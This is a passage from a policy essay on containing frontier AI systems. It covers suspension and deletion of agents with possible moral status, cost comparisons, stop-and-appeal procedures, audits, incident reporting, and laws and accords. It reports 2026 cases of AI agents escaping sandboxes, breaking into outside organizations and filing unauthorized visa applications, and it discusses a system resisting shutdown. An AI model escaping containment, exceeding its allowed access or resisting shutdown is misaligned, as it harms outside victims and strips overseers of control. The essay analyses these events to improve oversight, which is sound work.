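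Suspending a system has no close human equivalent. Unlike a prisoner, who experiences detention and grows older, a suspended program presumably experiences nothing and can resume where it stopped. Suspension may therefore be kinder than confinement in a box, where a system that can suffer keeps running and may keep suffering. But a suspended system does no work, and its developers cannot observe how it behaves.

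Storing model weights is affordable enough that companies already do it. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. But if the moral patient is a particular agent with its own memories, the developer would need to store those memories too.

OpenAI has in effect suspended the research model that did most of the damage in July 2026. This protects other people and can be reversed. Someone could still steal a stored model, so its developer has to guard it for as long as the model exists.

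Permanent suspension would amount to deletion, so Alexander and Simon want regular reviews at which the government has to justify continuing it. They also expect a credible promise of such reviews to make a capable system less likely to resist being switched off, since it would lose less by complying. But the promise is hard to make credible if the developer routinely deceives its systems during tests.

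### When danger and moral status are both uncertain

Suppose a developer has built an agent that has a lasting memory and sometimes asks for internet access. The developer puts the chance that the agent is dangerous at 10%. If unconfined, a dangerous agent would have a 5% chance of causing $10 billion of harm within a year. There is also a 15% chance that the agent is a moral patient. The developer plans to run 1,000 copies for a year and, to be cautious, counts each copy separately.

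The developer also needs a figure for the burden on each copy. United States federal law allows up to $50,000 in compensation for each year of wrongful imprisonment. The developer can use that as a rough placeholder for a year in a well-equipped box, which has an offline copy of the web and lets the agent keep its memory. A bare box offers neither, so the developer counts it as twice as bad. Compared with the well-equipped box, the developer counts suspension as a fifth as bad and deletion as 20 times as bad.

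| Option | Expected harm to people | Other costs | Burden if the agent is a moral patient | Total, with the burden weighted at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confinement | $50 million | $0 | $0 | $50 million |
| Bare box | $5 million | $20 million | $100 million | $40 million |
| Well-equipped box | $5 million | $22 million | $50 million | $34.5 million |
| Suspension | $0 | $40 million | $10 million | $41.5 million |
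| Deletion | $0 | $40 million | $1 billion | $190 million |

The developer should choose the well-equipped box. It costs $2 million more than the bare one and is equally safe, so it is worth the extra money if the chance that the agent is a moral patient is above 4%. If that chance is above about 33%, the developer should suspend the agent instead. Letting it out is never the best option in this example, even if the agent is certainly a moral patient, because suspension would burden it so little. Someone who thought suspension nearly as bad as imprisonment would reach a different conclusion.

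Whether the developer should confine the agent at all depends more on the danger it poses than on its moral status. If the chance that the agent is dangerous were 1% instead of 10%, the expected harm without confinement would be only $5 million, and the developer should leave it unconfined whatever its moral status.

The number of copies also matters, and the developer would do better to make fewer until it knows what they are. With 10,000 copies and the same risk to people, the weighted burden of the well-equipped box would rise to $75 million, and letting the agents out would appear to be the best way to handle them. With 100 copies, the weighted burden would be only $750,000. The developer would lose some work, but it could still study the agent and make more copies later.

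## Who decides and who checks: companies, evaluators and governments

A developer usually chooses the limits on its own AI systems, tests them and judges the results. It also pays for any delay, while much of the harm from a bad decision falls on outsiders. Better virtual machines don't change this, because people can still switch off a good sandbox or ignore its alarms. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue after a genuine alert.

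One remedy is to make developers pay for the harm their AI systems cause. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence and head of the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said of AI systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. But liability only works if victims know who harmed them and the company can afford to compensate them. Two of the organizations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. Someone other than the developer therefore has to be able to check the containment boundary before anyone is hurt.

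### Approving, stopping and appealing

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company assesses risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, according to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. An early version of the company's framework also had the group maintain a fast-track process for emergencies.

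The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives. When OpenAI (2024) created it, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who would have helped review his own decisions. He left a few months later. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, now chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano joined it in 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board the committee belongs to, the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, it receives regular reports on the technical assessment of current and future models. It can halt a model's release under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in 2025.

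That power would not have prevented the July breach, because the model that did most of the damage was never meant for release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which documents how the company meets its legal duties, has a similar gap. It applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal models only where they might get around oversight. A board committee can't approve every experiment, but it could decide which kinds need approval from someone outside the research team. It would be sensible to include runs with the usual refusals switched off, runs with a new kind of access, and the first run after a breach.

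Stopping a run should take fewer people than starting one. Suppose five people are on call and judge independently, each with a 40% chance of recognizing a dangerous run and wanting to stop it. If any one of them can stop it, the chance that someone does is about 92%. If three have to agree, it falls to about 32%. Letting one person decide also leads to more needless stops. If each person would wrongly stop 2% of harmless runs, the five together would stop almost 10% of them. That is acceptable if a stopped run can restart the next morning from a saved copy, but much less so if stopping it loses a month of work.

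A researcher whose run was stopped should be able to appeal to someone who isn't waiting for the results. A safety engineer who wanted to stop a run and was overruled also needs a way to appeal, which is easier to forget because nobody's work is held up. California law partly provides this by requiring large developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. That is far too slow for a run already under way. The engineer needs the phone number of someone on the board committee, and the run should stay paused until that person answers.

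### Pledges that a company can rewrite

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to OpenAI's framework, used to commit the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI's framework still requires a halt at the Critical level. This is stricter on paper, but the practical difference is smaller because OpenAI's own leadership decides when safeguards are adequate and may adjust them in response to a rival. Later in 2026, Anthropic paused some training and delayed its next model, although no pledge required it to.

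A pledge still has some value, because a company has to explain itself when it breaks or changes one. OpenAI, for example, commits to publishing and explaining material changes to its governance framework within 30 days. But a company is under the most pressure to drop a pledge when a rival is close behind and pausing would set the company back most, which is also when outsiders most need it to keep the pledge. I don't think a pledge the company can change should carry much weight in judging whether a system is safely contained.

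### Outside evaluators and the firms that developers share

An outside evaluator can visit, as METR and Redwood Research did for six days after the July breach, or work inside the company for longer. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to using such "embedded" evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator can see the live settings, watch how staff respond to an alert and check a repair a month later. But someone who spends a year among a company's engineers may start to share their view of what is reasonable, and the company may control what the evaluator sees and publishes. An evaluator therefore needs a written right to inspect any running job without notice and to report to the board committee without going through the executives.

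Several developers may use the same testing company, as OpenAI and Anthropic both used Irregular. A company that works with many developers learns faster than any one of them and can pass on a fix to all its clients, but its mistakes can also affect all of them. Suppose four developers each use a different tester, and each tester has an independent 5% chance of leaving a test environment online by mistake. The chance that all four developers are affected is one in 160,000. If they all use one tester that sets up every environment the same way, it is one in 20. The average number of affected developers is the same in both cases, but the shared mistake exposes many more outsiders at once. Each developer can reduce this risk with little effort by checking for itself that the environment is offline before the run starts.

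An older problem with audits is that the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this in a 2013 experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. In the experimental group, auditors were assigned at random, paid from a common fund and subject to spot checks. They were about 80% less likely to falsely report a polluting plant as compliant, and the plants then polluted less. Containment is harder to inspect than factory emissions, but the remedy isn't specific to pollution. Developers could pay into a fund, and a public body could assign the auditors and recheck a sample of their findings.

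### Reporting incidents

Developers disclosed many of the 2026 breakouts weeks or months late, and some only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. MeriTalk reports that in one case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton cited this as a reason to consider mandatory reporting.

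When a developer reports an incident late, the victim stays exposed and other developers can repeat the mistake. A reporting law could require a short warning within a day and an explanation of the cause once the developer knows it.

Governments also have to decide whether to punish companies that report incidents. In October the task force warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By November it was recommending leniency, though accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News, an Egyptian outlet relaying a Bloomberg report, describes a 12-month limit on liability meant to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defenses AI has overwhelmed.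 CNA's account of the same discussions also concerns victims of attacks, specifically operators of critical infrastructure.

Protecting a hospital that reports a break-in has little downside, because the hospital didn't cause it. But protecting the developer whose agent broke in weakens the developer's incentive to build a better boundary. American aviation has a workable compromise. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. For AI, a government could waive the fine for a prompt report, punish concealment heavily and leave victims free to sue.

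### What the law requires on containment itself

Most AI safety law tells developers to assess risks, publish documents and report disasters. It says very little about sandboxes.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires on containment | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | No specific method. Developers of the most capable models must reduce systemic risks and protect the models' cybersecurity | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
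| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they comply with the Act | Lists sandboxes among the protections for unreleased models, and accepts other measures that do the same job | Through the Act |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (Senate Bill 53) | In force | No specific method. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Up to $1 million per violation |
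| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No specific method. It largely follows California's approach | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Controls to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access | None |

The Code of Practice comes closest to a containment rule. It treats a model that might copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat, alongside disloyal employees, and lists sandboxes as one protection. OpenAI's framework, which serves as its public summary under the Code, follows the same scheme and states under "insider threats" that the company runs models in sandboxes, "with restricted egress by default". OpenAI wrote that before the summer of 2026. That July, the agents got out of the sandboxes, which had no direct internet connection and so arguably fitted the description.

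A containment commitment in a developer's framework may also be a legal duty in California, where a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. Developers there largely write their own legal duties on containment. This makes their promises enforceable, but it also gives them a reason to keep those promises vague, because a company that promises "appropriate" isolation can almost never be caught breaking its word, unlike one that promises to page someone within 30 minutes.

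The California law and OpenAI's framework focus on catastrophes, which they define as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The July breach did far less harm than that. California also requires reports when a loss of control causes death or injury, or when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception are exempt. It isn't clear that the attack on Hugging Face met any of these conditions. Under the European Code, companies should file a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. That provision fits such an attack better, although the Act is mainly about models that companies put on the market. A legislature that wants to learn from escapes before they become catastrophes should require a report whenever a model crosses a boundary it was meant to stay inside, whatever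 the damage.

Fines have to be large enough to deter violations. If a safeguard costs *C*, a violation brings a fine *F* and the chance of detection is *d*, a developer that cares only about money will comply when *dF* > *C*. It would not buy a $20 million sandbox to avoid a single $1 million fine, even if detection were certain. For a company with $40 billion in annual turnover, a fine of 3% is $1.2 billion, so any chance of detection above one in 60 would be enough. Few companies care only about the fine, and a public finding against them may hurt more. Still, a weak penalty needs frequent inspection, and neither California nor New York has anyone who routinely inspects sandboxes.

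### The White House accord and what followed

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The document is one page long, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers:

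- controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes them;
- an outside auditor;
- an independent board committee that reviews the audits and sees that the company acts on them.

The accord covers training, where many of the escapes happened, so it improves on rules tied to release. In December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same January date. But the standards are internal, so six companies could have very different boundaries and each pass an audit against its own standards.

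The accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", has no formal enforcement mechanism, but it may acquire some legal force indirectly. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A victim's lawyer could then ask why a developer had no outside auditor when its rivals did. The Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, could also take an interest in a company that signed the accord and did nothing to carry it out.

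In October, two security agencies, CISA and the NSA, led the writing of more detailed guidance, which urges frontier developers to harden their sandboxes and have them tested independently. Johnson (2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests, in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. A few days later, the agencies and NIST, the federal standards institute, listed ten practices for preparing for, handling and reporting incidents with rogue agents, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

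All of this is voluntary, and there seems to be no binding White House directive on containing AI systems. The two executive orders that Trump signed on the day of the accord concern terminology and a government website. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reports that a June directive told agencies to guard frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries. Protection against break-ins overlaps with containment, since both need a well-guarded network, but a data center that keeps intruders out may not stop an AI system from getting out.

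### Licensing, standards and agreements between countries

Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before training or releasing a model above some threshold. The regulator could base a release license on tests of the finished model. Before training, there is no model to test, so the regulator would have to base a training license on the planned amount of computation, the abilities of the previous model and the quality of the containment boundary. Computation is the easiest of these to verify but the least informative, since it doesn't show whether the model can hack or whether anyone has checked the network.

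The United States has moved away from licensing. An executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary process in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Earlier drafts had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Agencies use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. The order states that it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains. Congress could still create a licensing system. But even a mandatory version of the June process would start too late for containment, because a developer must train and test a model before handing it over.

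Mandatory containment standards look more promising to me. They could apply from the first day of training, and an inspector can test a boundary without knowing how dangerous the model inside it is. Choosing what to measure is difficult, but it would be better to measure results than to require a particular technology. A rule requiring virtual machines would be easy to check, but it would go out of date, and OpenAI's agents escaped from hardened ones. An inspector could instead stage an escape without warning and time how long the developer takes to pause the run, or ask for a list of every service the sandbox can reach and look for one that isn't on it.

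Few government agencies have people who can check how AI systems are contained. Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. American nuclear operators created one in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, because an accident at one plant threatened the whole industry. Its inspectors had the expertise, and a government regulator that could close plants backed them. An AI body without such a regulator would have little power over a member that ignored it.

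Containment agreements between countries are hard to verify. An inspector can count chips or measure a data center's electricity use, but checking a containment boundary means examining network settings and software that a rival would want to keep secret. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend faster work on technologies that would let parties who distrust each other verify an agreement. Containment is in one way easier to negotiate than a general slowdown, because each country benefits when the other's models stay inside their sandboxes, and neither has to give up much of any technical lead. Governments could begin by warning each other about escaped agents, which requires no inspections.

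### Moats and relocation

Critics most often object that all such rules protect large companies from competition. Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting corporations use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create a "moat". Fixed costs do favor large companies. A $20 million compliance program would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $40 billion, but 40% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million.

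Tying the duty to what a company runs would answer the objection. A small business that uses someone else's model in an ordinary sandbox shouldn't need an auditor. A company that spends $500 million on a single training run can afford $20 million to contain it, even if the company is new. The objection is stronger against a license, because a regulator can delay a newcomer for months, and strongest if the established companies write the standard. Two of the tests Fist and colleagues set for a good policy are that it should not concentrate power in a few companies and should not put more cautious companies at a disadvantage. A voluntary accord does badly on the second test, since a company that refuses to sign avoids the cost.

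Strict rules could also push work to countries without them. Europe limits this by regulating whoever sells in its market, wherever the company trained its model. That doesn't help with a research model that nobody sells. A rule on containing training runs has to apply where the computers are, and a developer can rent computers abroad. Moving can be difficult, since a large cluster needs power, chips and staff, and governments can restrict chip exports. But a model that escapes from a badly run data center can attack servers in any country, including the one its developer left.
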